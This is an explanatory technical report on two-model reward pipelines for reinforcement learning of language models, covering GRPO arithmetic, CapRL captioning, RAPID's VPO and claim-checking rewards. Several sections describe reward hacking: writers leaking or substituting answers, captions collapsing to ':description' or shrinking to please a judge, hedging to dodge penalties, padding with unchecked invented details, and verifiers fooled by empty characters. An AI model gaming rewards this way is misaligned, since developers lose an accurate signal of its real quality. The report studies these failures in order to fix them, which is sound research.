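# Two-model pipelines for generating verifiable rewards in reinforcement learning for language models

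## How a second model turns free text into a checkable reward

Developers use a two-model pipeline for verifiable rewards to train a language model, by reinforcement learning, in kinds of writing that no program can mark as right or wrong. The model in training writes a text, such as a description of a picture or a hint for a mathematics problem. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, uses the text to answer a question with a known correct answer. The first model receives a reward when the second model answers correctly.

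Papers tend to name the two models after their tasks. Here, the *writer* is the model being trained, which papers may call a captioner, refiner, critic, teacher or hinter. The *answerer* is the fixed model, which they may call a solver, reasoner, generator or student. The *intermediate text* is what the writer passes to the answerer, and the *reference answer* is the known correct answer.

### Rewards that a program can compute

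A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and adding it to the text produces a whole response. The network acquires most of its knowledge by predicting the next token in a huge body of text. The largest model in K2-Horizon, a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in this first stage, according to the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026).

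Reinforcement learning comes later, and the model no longer has text to imitate. It attempts a task, something outside the model scores the attempt, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call a model trained this way a *policy*, an older term for any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the response.

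Developers used to train the policy mostly against a reward model, which they fitted to human preferences between responses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the shift since then towards verifiable rewards, where a fixed function checks the answer instead of a reward model. A verifiable reward is a training score based on an objective check, such as an exact match or a passed test. The developers of Mellum 2, a coding model from the software company JetBrains, used verifiable rewards because every prompt in their training set had a programmatic check. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mellum 2 Technical Report* that this let them avoid a learned reward model, whose noise could swamp the training signal.

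The check can be very simple. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in about a dozen lines of Python. The code searches the response for a boxed expression or a line starting with "final answer", trims the spaces, compares the result with the stored answer, and returns 1 or 0.

K2-Horizon shows how models are currently trained with such a check. Before training its reasoning specialist, the K2 Team had the model attempt each candidate task eight times and threw out those it solved seven or eight times. They kept 7,500 of the hardest remaining tasks, mainly in mathematics, science and coding. During training, the model wrote 16 responses to each task. Fixed rules scored coding, logic and multiple-choice tasks, and a separate language model was available as a fallback scorer for mathematics and science. In this *single-model training*, the baseline for any two-model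 pipeline, the same model reasons, states the answer, and has its weights updated according to whether that answer was right.

A verifiable reward is objective in the sense that anyone can rerun the check and get the same result, but that result can still be wrong. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because of a difference in form. Rules of this kind struggle to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours", for example. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that reliability differs by 41 percentage points between widely used checkers, and that how they handle blank spaces matters more than how they handle mathematics.

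### Putting an answerer between the text and the check

If a model is asked when the last bus leaves according to a photographed timetable, a program can compare its answer, "23:40", with the reference answer. A description of the photograph can't be checked this way, because thousands of different descriptions would be accurate, and some of them would be useless to a person who wants to catch a bus. A program that looks for the solution can't score a hint for an algebra problem either, because a good hint doesn't contain the solution. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* that they use a second model because the final solution can't be extracted directly from a caption.

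The two-model pipeline passes the free text to a second model and applies an exact check to that model's output. One alternative is to count the words a new description shares with a stored reference description, but *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) finds such overlap scores too limited for long, complex captions.

Let x be the input to the writer, q the question, y* the reference answer, π the writer and F the answerer. One round of training then has three steps:

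1. The writer samples an intermediate text z from π(z | x).
2. The answerer reads the text, usually together with the question, and returns an answer a = F(q, z).
3. The reward is R(z) = 1 if a = y*, and 0 otherwise.

The input x may or may not include the question. Gou and colleagues use this rule with a text-only reasoning model as F. In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the writer rewrites the question q itself, and F receives only the rewritten version, z.

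A single question is a crude test of a long text, because the answerer might guess right from a poor description or slip up on a good one. Xing and colleagues therefore have the answerer take several questions about each description and set the reward to the share it gets right, which allows fractions like 0.75 instead of only 0 or 1. They use only multiple-choice questions, so an exact match is enough to check an answer and most formatting problems disappear. However, with four options, guessing earns 0.25 on average even if the description is blank. *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes how Tencent excluded multiple-choice and true/false problems from its single-model training to avoid rewarding guessing. A two-model pipeline can probably tolerate a fixed guessing rate more easily, because it relies on the difference between texts' scores and guessing raises them all, though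 it also makes the differences smaller and noisier.

No gradient passes through F. To see why none has to, write s(z) for the chance that the answerer is right after reading z. The writer's expected reward on input x is the sum of π(z | x) · s(z) over all possible texts. Training changes π. It does not touch the weights of F, so for any particular text s(z) is a constant, and the derivative of the sum works out to

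∇J = the average, over sampled texts z, of R(z) · ∇ log π(z | x).

Only the writer needs to be differentiated. The answerer is part of the environment, like the search engine or code sandbox in ordinary agent training. The K2 Team similarly mask out the text that tools return, so that their model learns only from tokens it produced. The answerer can therefore be a black box, even a commercial model that developers reach only over the internet, and Zhou and colleagues define theirs as a black box. Treating the answerer this way also means that the writer gets very little information per attempt. If one wrong digit in the third line of a description makes the answerer fail, the writer receives only a low score that doesn't identify the error.

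### From rewards to updates: GRPO

Most of these pipelines use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in the DeepSeekMath training recipe, to turn rewards into weight changes. The earlier standard method, proximal policy optimization, needs an extra network to predict the expected reward, and that network is typically as large as the model being trained. GRPO removes this network, which *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* estimates roughly halves the memory and compute needed for training. Instead, the writer produces several texts for the same input, and GRPO uses their average reward as the expected reward.

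Each text i in the group gets an *advantage*,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where Rᵢ is its reward, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation. The optimizer raises the probability of texts with a positive advantage and lowers that of texts with a negative one, in proportion to its size.

Suppose the writer produces four descriptions of one photograph, and the answerer uses each description to answer the same four questions. It gets three right with the first description, two with the second, two with the third and one with the fourth.

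| Text | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 | about +1.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | about −1.41 |

The mean is 0.5. The squared differences from it are 0.0625, 0, 0 and 0.0625, which average 0.03125, so the standard deviation σ is about 0.177. Dividing 0.25 by 0.177 gives an advantage of 1.41. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) defines σ this way, dividing by the group size. Software that divides by the group size minus one gives 1.22. Every token of a text gets the same advantage, so in the first description a sentence of padding is treated the same as the line that gave the departure time. Only repetition over many groups can distinguish the two.

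Dividing by σ can amplify noise in the rewards. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 produce exactly the same advantages as the rewards in the table, although the texts hardly differ. If all four descriptions deserve 0.50 but a lucky guess raises one to 0.75, that one gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. The lucky description thus gets a larger advantage than the first description in the table got for its quality. Some developers omit the division. Kojic and colleagues, for instance, only subtract the mean of the other rewards in the group, which gives +0.33, 0, 0 and −0.33 for the worked case.

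When every text in a group earns the same reward, the group provides no training signal. Each reward equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero, and so is the denominator, σ. Developers either discard the group, as the K2 Team do, or add a tiny constant to the denominator so that all the advantages are zero. If eight attempts all fail or all succeed, the optimizer has no contrast between success and failure to use. For rewards of 0 or 1, Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the update from a group of G attempts with k successes is proportional to √(k(G − k)) / G, which is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all of them fail or all succeed.

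Unanimous groups, in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, are common. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a 5% success rate and eight attempts, that is 66%. Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems with measured success rates.

In single-model training, a unanimous group means that the task is too easy or too hard for the policy. In a two-model pipeline, it may have little to do with the writer. The answerer may be able to answer correctly whatever the text contains, or it may be too weak to use even an excellent text. In both cases, the compute spent on writer samples and answerer calls yields no useful information. The choice of answerer therefore matters, and Zhou and colleagues switch between weaker and stronger answerers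 during training.

### What each party may see

The pipelines differ mainly in which model receives the question, the raw input (such as an image or a long document) and the reference answer. The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind of pipeline, though individual systems depart from it.

| Kind of pipeline | Question | Raw input | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, question-blind | answerer only | writer only | neither |
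| Evidence, question-aware | both | writer only | neither |
| Hint | both | none besides the question | neither |
| Rewritten question | writer sees the original, answerer the new version | none besides the question | neither |
| Critique | both, along with a draft answer | none besides the question | neither |
| Explanation with the answer in view | both | none besides the question | writer only |

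A *question-blind* writer produces its text without seeing the question the answerer will face, while a *question-aware* writer sees it first. Xing and colleagues' image captioner belongs in the first row, Gou and colleagues' captioner in the second, and Zhou and colleagues' query refiner in the fourth. Critiques also require a first attempt at the answer, which the answerer revises after reading the critique.

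In every row, the answerer works without the reference answer. If it had the reference, it would be right whatever the text said, and the reward would not depend on what the writer wrote. Only the program that compares the answerer's answer with the reference always needs the reference.

A question-blind writer cannot solve the problem, so about the only way it can raise its reward is to describe more of the image, and it must also cover details nobody will ask about. A question-aware writer can pick out what is relevant, but it can also work out the answer itself and pass that along. In the last row of the table, the writer would only have to copy the answer.

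### Answerer, judge and verifier

Three different models can stand between a text and its reward, and papers do not use the names consistently.

An answerer attempts the task. It produces an answer of its own and offers no opinion of the text that helped it.

A verifier decides whether a candidate answer agrees with the reference answer. It is often a program, but it can also be a language model. Hunyuan-A13B's developers use a small model that returns 1 or 0 and ignores differences in formatting, units or synonyms. Such models accept many correct answers that rigid rules reject, but they introduce a new vulnerability to simple tricks. Huang and colleagues could fool most of the model-based verifiers they tried with tricks as simple as inserting empty characters or garbled text.

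A judge grades the quality of a response against given criteria and doesn't need a single correct answer. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model decides whether a response meets each item on a grading list, adding points for desirable items and subtracting them for undesirable ones. This model is a judge, although the paper's title uses the word "verifier". In *K2-Horizon*, the search specialist gets its reward from an "LLM judge" that decides whether the submitted answer matches the known one, so this model functions as a verifier. The specialist for office documents gets a continuous grade from a model that is a judge in the sense defined here.

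Judges, answerers and verifiers fail differently. A judge that reads captions may favor long ones or short ones, and training will exploit that bias. Xing and colleagues report both problems when a model's opinion serves as the reward for captions. An answerer doesn't grade the text, so length helps the writer only if the extra words lead to more right answers. Still, its reward measures only how useful a text was to one fixed model on one set of questions, which is narrower than quality. A description with a glaring error will get full marks if no question touches the error and the answers are all right. Most pipelines also need a verifier to check the answers, even if it is only a line of code that compares two letters, and any mistakes it makes carry over into the reward.

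### Answer leakage and reward shortcuts

*Answer leakage* occurs when the intermediate text gives away the answer, so the answerer can be right without using the text's description or reasoning. For the problem 12 × 7, "it comes to 84" leaks the answer, whereas "split 12 into 10 and 2" is only a hint.

A *reward shortcut*, also called reward hacking, is any way of raising the reward without improving what its designers meant it to measure. Leakage is one example. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a separate bonus of 0.2 to any response that contains "Step" or "Therefore", so a model could get the bonus by putting "Therefore" in front of meaningless text.

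## Descriptions written without seeing the question

In CapRL, the captioning method of Xing and colleagues, the model that writes the description gets only an image and a general instruction to describe it, not the question. In principle, this should reward descriptions that are complete and accurate. Whether it rewards accuracy is disputed, and several papers from 2026 try to improve the accuracy reward.

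### One round of CapRL

The writer is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) from Alibaba. The answerer is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model of the same size and family. For each image, the writer samples a group of descriptions. To score a description c, the training program draws N questions from the M that belong to the image, shuffles the options of each, and puts them to the answerer one by one. The reward is the share of correct answers:

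R(c) = (1/N) · Σₖ 1[F(c, shuffle(qₖ)) = yₖ*], for k = 1, …, N,

where F is the answerer, yₖ* is the reference answer to the k-th question drawn, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares the descriptions within the group.

The options need to be shuffled because language models tend to pick some option letters more often than others. If the answerer favours C and the right answer is always C, even a useless description can earn the reward. The same question can be asked more than once for each description, with the options in a new order each time.

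The answerer's prompt requires it to rely strictly on the description, even when the answer seems obvious, and includes a fifth option for questions that can't be answered from the description. In one of the prompt's examples, the description mentions a child waving a British flag, and the question is about the flag's color. The correct answer is the fifth option, because the description doesn't mention colors. If the answerer obeyed this rule, the writer would have to include even facts that everyone knows.

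### Which questions survive the filter

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger vision-language model, wrote five multiple-choice questions with answers for each image. The images were a mix of photographs, charts and documents. The model's answers serve as the reference answers, so a wrong one would reward descriptions that repeat the mistake.

Xing and colleagues keep a question only if a vision-language model V answers it correctly with the image and fails without it:

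V(q, image) = y* and V(q) ≠ y*.

The first condition removes many questions with wrong or unclear reference answers. The second removes questions that can be answered from common sense or the wording alone, such as one about the color of a lawn. Because V's answers vary, it tries each question four times with shuffled options, and the filter applies thresholds to its accuracy with and without the image. About 75,000 images and their questions remained.

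V is Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the answerer is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so a question that V can't guess may still be easy for the answerer to guess, although the two models are related and their guesses probably overlap. Four attempts also give only a rough estimate of how often V guesses correctly. If the threshold allowed one correct blind answer out of four, a question that V guesses half the time would pass with probability 5/16, or about 31%. The first condition also means that a detail that a 3-billion-parameter model can't make out in the image rarely becomes a question, even if the 72-billion-parameter model detected it.

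Guessable questions do only limited harm in training. Xing and colleagues trained one writer on 20,000 examples that passed the filter and another on 20,000 that failed it. The writer trained on failed examples scored 1.1 points lower on average over five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). On InfoVQA, which asks about infographics, the untrained model scored 40.2, the writer trained on rejected questions 58.9 and the writer trained on accepted ones 60.2, so training on rejected questions was enough to get most of the gain. The filter is strict, and many of the questions it rejects reveal only a little about their answers. A guessable question also tends to give every description in a group the same score, so it mostly wastes a training example rather than misleading the writer.

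### Noise and the guessing floor

Suppose the answerer is right on 60% of draws when given a certain description. The reward is the average of N draws, each scored 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4 / N). That is about 0.49 for one question, 0.24 for four, 0.17 for eight and 0.12 for sixteen. If a second description has a true accuracy of 70%, the difference between the two rewards at eight questions has a standard deviation of about 0.24. This is more than twice the true difference of 0.10, so the worse description will often get the higher reward.

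More draws help only up to a point. An image has at most five questions, so sixteen draws mostly repeat them. This gives a good estimate of how well the description serves those questions, but provides no more information about how well it covers the rest of the image.

Guessing shrinks the differences in accuracy between descriptions. If a description settles a share s of the questions and the answerer guesses among four options on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/4. Descriptions that settle 40% and 60% of the questions then score 0.55 and 0.70, so a gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.15. CapRL's prompt adds a fifth option for questions the answerer can't answer. Choosing it scores zero, which lowers the 25% floor from guessing by an amount that depends on how often the 3-billion-parameter answerer follows the instruction. *LineupRL* (2026) adapts CapRL to time-series charts as a baseline for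 another method. In that baseline, the answerer's accuracy starts at 28.7%, close to the four-option floor, and reaches 61.9% at the best checkpoint.

Given how noisy the reward is, CapRL is surprisingly insensitive to N, the number of draws per description. Xing and colleagues report an average of 47.3 over five benchmarks with one draw, 47.6 with two, 48.4 with four and 48.3 with eight, compared with 40.6 for the untrained model. They attribute the weaker result at N = 1 to the answerer's bias toward certain letters, which a single shuffle can't average out. In another ablation, one question per image gave 48.0, and two or three different questions gave 48.5.

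One question per image is probably enough because the model writing the description doesn't see the question. It has to cover every detail the question might be about, whereas a model that saw the question could ignore the rest of the image. Over tens of thousands of images, the questions cover every kind of content, and the noise in the rewards averages out across updates.

### Results on captions and pretraining

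Xing and colleagues tested the trained writer in Prism, an evaluation framework in which one model describes an image and a fixed text-only model answers benchmark questions from the description. Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average over 11 benchmarks from 39.9 to 48.3, the same score as Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The gain was 24.6 points on InfoVQA and 14.9 on ChartQA, but only 0.8 on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems. Charts and infographics are full of numbers and labels that the writer can copy into a description, while the mathematics problems also need reasoning that the answerer may not manage.

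The Prism test is nearly the same as the training reward. Its answerer was a fine-tuned version of the one used in training, and it did the same job. The result shows that the skill carries over to new images and questions, but it can't show that the descriptions are good in ways the reward doesn't measure.

The pretraining experiment is better evidence. The trained writer captioned 5 million images, and Xing and colleagues used the captions to train other vision-language models. The table gives each model's average over 12 benchmarks, and the rows differ only in the captions used in the middle stage of training. ShareGPT4V and DenseFusion are existing caption collections.

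| Captions in the middle stage | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | InternLM2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 58.7 | 55.6 |
| ShareGPT4V, 1 million | 56.7 | 59.0 | 56.4 |
| DenseFusion, 1 million | 57.1 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| CapRL, 1 million | 59.7 | 62.2 | 59.6 |
| CapRL, 5 million | 62.0 | 63.8 | 62.2 |

The collections contain different images, which could account for some of the gap. To test this, the team had CapRL recaption the ShareGPT4V and DenseFusion images. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the averages rose from 56.7 to 58.7 and from 57.1 to 59.9, so most of the advantage comes from the captions. The gains were largest on InfoVQA (6.0 points with the ShareGPT4V images and 5.6 with the DenseFusion images) and on MM-Vet, a broad test of vision-language skills (5.1 and 9.7 points). On GQA, which asks about everyday photographs, a million CapRL captions did slightly worse than DenseFusion's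 (61.6 against 62.5).

The team also replaced the answerer with a judge that looks at the image and grades the caption from 1 to 5. With UnifiedReward, a 3-billion-parameter reward model, captions shrank until the writer produced only the string ":description". The Prism average fell to 38.4, below the untrained model. Xing and colleagues suspect that UnifiedReward had learned from the short captions common in image-generation data. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the judge, captions grew longer, and one caption of a survey chart included paragraphs about how comprehensive and well structured it was. The average with this judge was 42.5, above the untrained model but well below 48.3.

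Both judges were small, so a stronger one might not have failed. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tested this with Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, a large commercial model, which graded captions from 0 to 10. The reward climbed quickly while the captions became much shorter. The writer made fewer false claims, mainly by claiming less, and left out more of the important facts. With the better judge, the captions did not collapse into nonsense, but the writer could still easily raise a single overall grade by saying less.

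### Video and generated images

Xing, Penghui Yang and colleagues extended the method to video in *CapRL++* (2026). They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 100,000 image examples and then on 20,000 video examples, with some questions about when an event happens. A small extra reward checks that the timestamps in the description are valid and in order. In the video version of Prism, the model's average score rose from 41.2 to 47.5, above the 46.0 of a model from the same family with nearly sixty times as many parameters. Training with a judge-based reward gave 44.7, a less poor result than in the image experiments.

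Captions from this captioning model were also useful as pretraining data. A 4-billion-parameter video model trained on them averaged 45.9 across eight benchmarks, compared with 39.6 when trained on captions of the same videos by OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 80% of that gain comes from three benchmarks that test whether the model can locate an event in time, and the new captions contain explicit timestamps.

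The same paper reverses the pipeline for image generation. The model being trained generates an image from a prompt, and a fixed vision-language model answers questions about the prompt from the image alone. The overall score of FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, rose from 59.92 to 71.77 on a test of how well images follow their prompts. This pipeline uses the same reward as the text pipelines covered here, but falls outside that group because the first model passes an image to the second.

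### False details that no question asks about

Xing and colleagues call their reward objective, and the check behind it is objective, but it can't catch an error that no question covers. If a description invents a cat on the windowsill and all the questions are about the kettle, the invented cat doesn't lower the reward.

The reward encourages the writer to state details it is unsure of. Suppose the writer has a chance r of getting a detail right. If no question touches the detail, including it doesn't change the reward. If one does, including it lets the answerer be right with probability about r, while leaving it out earns an average of 0.25 if the answerer guesses, or 0 if the answerer picks the fifth option. So the writer gains by including any detail it is more than 25% sure of. If the answerer always picks the fifth option when a detail is missing, the writer gains by including any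 detail that has some chance of being right. Exams that don't penalize wrong answers encourage guessing in the same way. The main restraint is that a false detail might confuse the answerer about something else.

One caption that Xing and colleagues present as a success describes a couple on a garden bench and identifies some tall plants as green onions or garlic chives. It also adds a likely Latin species name, which a question would be unlikely to ask about.

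Length is the most visible symptom. When Xing and colleagues trained on video without a length term in the reward, descriptions kept growing to cover more possible questions, and over 30% were cut off at the maximum length. They then added a reward term that is constant up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072, which shortened the descriptions while keeping scores comparable. This term limits how much the writer can list, but it doesn't penalize a false item more than a true one.

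Findings differ on whether accuracy suffers. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, split captions into single claims and had a vision-language model check each against the image. They found CapRL slightly less accurate than the model it started from. They also plot a training run in which claim accuracy drops late on while the reward keeps rising. The table shows their figures beside those from *CapRL++*. Each pair gives the scores before and after training, and higher is better.

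| Evaluation | Coverage | Accuracy of what is stated |
|---|---|---|
| Images, Tang and colleagues | 45.8 → 51.1 | 67.8 → 66.9 |
| Images, HAT | 59.3 → 73.7 | 79.3 → 80.5 |
| Video, Dream-1K | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 |
| Video, CaReBench actions | 23.9 → 40.6 | 81.5 → 70.5 |
| Video, CaReBench objects | 29.9 → 54.8 | 80.3 → 70.6 |

Coverage rises in every case. Accuracy barely changes for images, rising slightly in one evaluation and falling slightly in the other, but it falls by 7 to 11 points for video. Xing and colleagues attribute this fall to denser captions, which have more chances to contain errors and mention true details that the shorter reference captions lack. Details missing from the references may explain part of the fall. More chances for error can't explain it alone, because accuracy here is the share of statements judged correct, and adding statements as reliable as the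 existing ones would leave that share unchanged. The added details must be less reliable or less often confirmed by the reference.

### Checking the description itself

Tang and colleagues keep the question-based reward and add a second one that checks the caption's claims. They break the caption into at most five claims, and a fixed vision-language model scores each from 0 to 1 against the image. The second reward can't replace the first, because a model can make fewer mistakes by saying less. In an ablation on images containing text, training on claim accuracy alone raised accuracy from 82.3 to 83.6 but lowered coverage from 50.2 to 40.5. With both rewards, accuracy was 83.1 and coverage was 55.3.

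*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses no questions. A fixed model receives the image, the writer's caption and a reference caption of the same image. It identifies facts found only in the reference and contradictions between the two captions, then checks the image to decide which caption is right. It grades correctness, completeness and text quality in whole numbers from 0 to 10, and these grades enter the reward with weights of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. In this report's terms the model is a judge, not an answerer, so VCap lacks the exact-match check that made CapRL attractive.

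The reference caption can be mediocre. In the first round, the untrained writer produced it. Lu and colleagues justify this with a small probability model. Let an image contain N facts, of which the reference mentions m, and let the caption make e false claims, each about a different one of the N facts. If all of these fall at random, the chance that none of the false claims touches a fact in the reference is

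(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with e factors.

With 20 facts, 5 of them in the reference, and 2 false claims, the probability that neither false claim concerns a fact in the reference is 15/20 × 14/19, or about 0.55. With 10 facts in the reference, it drops to 0.24. A richer reference exposes errors more often, but even a poor one penalizes them on average. References also reward completeness on average, so the best caption is complete and free of errors whatever the reference contains.

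The argument depends on the reference being a random sample of the facts, which is doubtful. Lu and colleagues object that question generators produce questions only about prominent things, and a caption by the untrained writer presumably has the same bias. The invented cat is also a problem for the model, since it doesn't contradict a reference that never mentions the windowsill. The judge may still catch the cat, because its instructions are to look for objects that aren't in the image.

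In the ablations, the gain in factuality depended on the correctness grade. Training raised the factuality score from 76.3 to 81.5, but without that grade the score ended at 76.0. Removing the image from the judge's input barely changed the score (81.4), while removing the reference caption lowered it to 76.3. Most of the useful signal therefore came from comparing two texts, which is surprising for a method that relies on the image to settle disputes.

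After a second round, with new references written by the trained model, VCap reached a factuality of 86.4, compared with 63.8 for CapRL in the same evaluation. The gap overstates the difference between the rewards, because VCap started from a newer 8-billion-parameter model that already scored 76.3. Factuality scores also depend heavily on the setup. *CapRL++* reports 80.5 for its image captioner on other images. In Prism, the two methods tied at 66.6, although CapRL had the weaker starting model. The question-based reward is therefore still competitive when descriptions only need to let another model answer questions.

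Two other methods grade the parts of a caption separately. In *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a grading list for each image, based on what several other captioners noticed and the caption's writer missed. *ClaimDiff-RL* counts errors claim by claim, on the grounds that a question-based reward can hide which claim caused a success or failure. It also deducts points for repeated hedging, such as "possibly" or "A or B", which a model could otherwise use to avoid the penalty for false claims.

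All of these methods again depend on a model's judgment. Lu and colleagues found that VCap's reward agreed with human rankings on 61.1% of caption pairs for 500 images, counting ties as agreement, compared with 50% expected by chance. People still ranked VCap's captions first on average, and confirmed 494 errors in them, about one per image, compared with 996 in those from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But VCap's captions averaged 1,511 words, roughly four times the length of GPT-5.4's, so penalizing errors did not stop the captioning model from listing everything.

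## Evidence written with the question in view

A writer that sees the question can leave most of the image out of its text. If the question asks what percentage of a school's pupils are in Grade 2, the writer can give the five numbers in a pie chart and omit the colors of the segments. But it can also do the division itself and write "about 24%". The answerer will be right in both cases, so a reward that only checks the answer will be the same for both texts.

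Gou and colleagues show captions of such a pie chart by a 3-billion-parameter writer. When trained without the answerer's reward, the writer only copied out the question. With that reward, it listed the number of pupils in each grade (79, 96, 73, 58 and 91) and left the percentage to the answerer. In another example, the question is whether two graphs have the same structure. The trained writer described the connections in both, then added that the graphs don't match.

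### RAPID and Visual Perception Optimization

A vision-language model contains a text model, and newer text models reason much better than the ones inside existing vision-language models. Replacing the inner model means repeating the compute-intensive training that connects it to images. RAPID, a system by Gou and colleagues, instead keeps the existing vision-language model as the writer and has a newer text-only model do the reasoning as the answerer.

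In use, the answerer receives the question, along with a question-aware caption and a tentative solution, both produced by the writer. Its prompt warns that the solution may be wrong, but tells the answerer to keep it unless there is enough evidence against it.

Before reinforcement learning, ordinary captions worked better than question-aware ones, probably because the writer's earlier training had included far more ordinary captioning. Afterwards, the system with a 7-billion-parameter writer averaged 53.2 over seven benchmarks with question-aware captions and 51.1 with ordinary ones. During training, the reward rose steadily with question-aware captions but only oscillated with ordinary ones. Xing and colleagues did get a question-blind writer to improve, but they used questions that a small model could answer by looking at the image. RAPID trains on mathematics and science problems, where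 the answerer can fail for reasons unrelated to the caption, so the reward is probably a much noisier guide to what an all-purpose caption should include.

The training method is Visual Perception Optimization (VPO). One round works as follows:

1. The writer receives an image and a question and samples four captions. The prompt tells it twice not to answer the question.
2. The answerer reads the question and one caption, without the tentative solution, and gives a final answer. In training, the answerer is R1-Distilled-7B, a text model that learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model.
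3. A program compares this answer with the reference answer and sets R̂ to 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.
4. The writer model itself, prompted with a few examples, checks whether the text contains a caption at all.

The reward for a text z is then

R(z) = R̂(z) − λ · 1[R̂(z) = 1 and z contains no caption], with λ = 0.1.

GRPO turns the four rewards into advantages as usual, including dividing by the standard deviation. The training set has 38,870 questions. Most writers go through 200 steps of single-model GRPO, in which they answer the questions themselves, before VPO begins.

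### Solutions in place of captions

The last term of the reward is a penalty, added because the writer began to solve the problems instead of describing the images when Gou and colleagues trained without it. Outputs containing a valid caption quickly became rare. With the penalty, the share of valid captions stayed above 95% until about step 150, which is also the checkpoint they use for the 7-billion-parameter writer.

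It is a little surprising that 0.1 is enough, because a bare solution that leads to a right answer still earns 0.9, while a caption that fails earns 0. Suppose one caption succeeds, one bare solution succeeds and two captions fail. The rewards are 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.10, +0.89, −1.00 and −1.00, so the bare solution gets nearly as much reinforcement as the successful caption.

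Suppose that all four texts succeed and one is a bare solution. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, and the advantages are +0.58 for each caption and −1.73 for the solution. Without the penalty, this group would provide no signal. Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify meaningless noise, but here it gives a small penalty a large effect. The penalty therefore mainly affects questions for which captions are already good enough.

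Captioning earns more reward on average than solving if the answerer's success rate with captions is more than 0.9 times its rate with bare solutions. In RAPID, the answerer reasons better than the writer, so this condition should usually hold. It might not hold with a strong writer and a weak answerer, in which case a larger λ would probably be necessary.

Gou and colleagues also audited the caption check by hand on 400 outputs of a trained writer. They found 381 valid captions and 19 outputs that were bare solutions or otherwise invalid. The check wrongly flagged 2 valid captions and missed 5 invalid outputs. They call it highly accurate, which is fair for the sample as a whole, but it missed about a quarter of the outputs it was meant to catch. One invalid output introduced a description of the image but then derived a circumference of 25.12 cm instead.

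The check also allows a solution alongside a caption, as in the example with the two graphs. Gou and colleagues argue that banning solutions would go too far. If the question asks what time a clock shows, for example, a good description of the clock contains the answer. They report that a stricter check, which penalized any part of a solution, gave an average of 51.1, about a point lower than with no check.

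That result is hard to trust because, on all seven benchmarks, the scores printed for the stricter check are identical to those for two runs that changed the answerer instead. Some of these figures are almost certainly copying errors, so it remains uncertain how much a stricter check hurts performance.

Solutions also caused trouble when the designers supplied them on purpose. RAPID's answerer benefits from seeing the tentative solution when the system is in use, but including it during training hurt results. With the 7-billion-parameter writer, the final average fell from 53.2 to 49.5, below the 50.5 achieved without VPO. With the 3-billion-parameter writer, it fell only from 47.9 to 47.4, still above the 46.1 without VPO.

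The answerer can take its answer from the tentative solution and ignore the caption. Good and poor captions then tend to get the same reward, and most of the remaining differences in reward are unrelated to the captions. GRPO still computes updates from those differences. At inference, relying on the solution does no harm, because no model is learning from the result and the solution is additional evidence.

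### What each component adds

The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter writer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Where there is an answerer, it is Qwen3-8B, a newer text model of similar size.

| System | Average |
|---|---|
| Original model, answering alone | 42.0 |
| After single-model GRPO, answering alone | 45.9 |
| Untrained writer with answerer | 47.5 |
| Writer after GRPO, with answerer | 50.5 |
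| Writer after GRPO and VPO without the caption penalty, with answerer | 52.2 |
| Writer after GRPO and VPO with the caption penalty, with answerer | 53.2 |

The 5.5-point increase from 42.0 to 47.5 involves no training and isolates the effect of letting a better reasoner produce the answer. It is larger than the 3.9-point gain from single-model GRPO. On MathVision, the visual mathematics benchmark on which CapRL barely helped, adding the answerer raised the score from 25.8 to 40.4.

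The next 3.0 points come from training the writer to solve problems itself, which improves the tentative solutions it passes on. Only the last two rows use the answerer's success as a reward. That reward adds 1.7 points, and discouraging the writer from replacing captions with solutions adds another 1.0. So VPO contributes 2.7 of the 11.2 points the full system gains over the original model.

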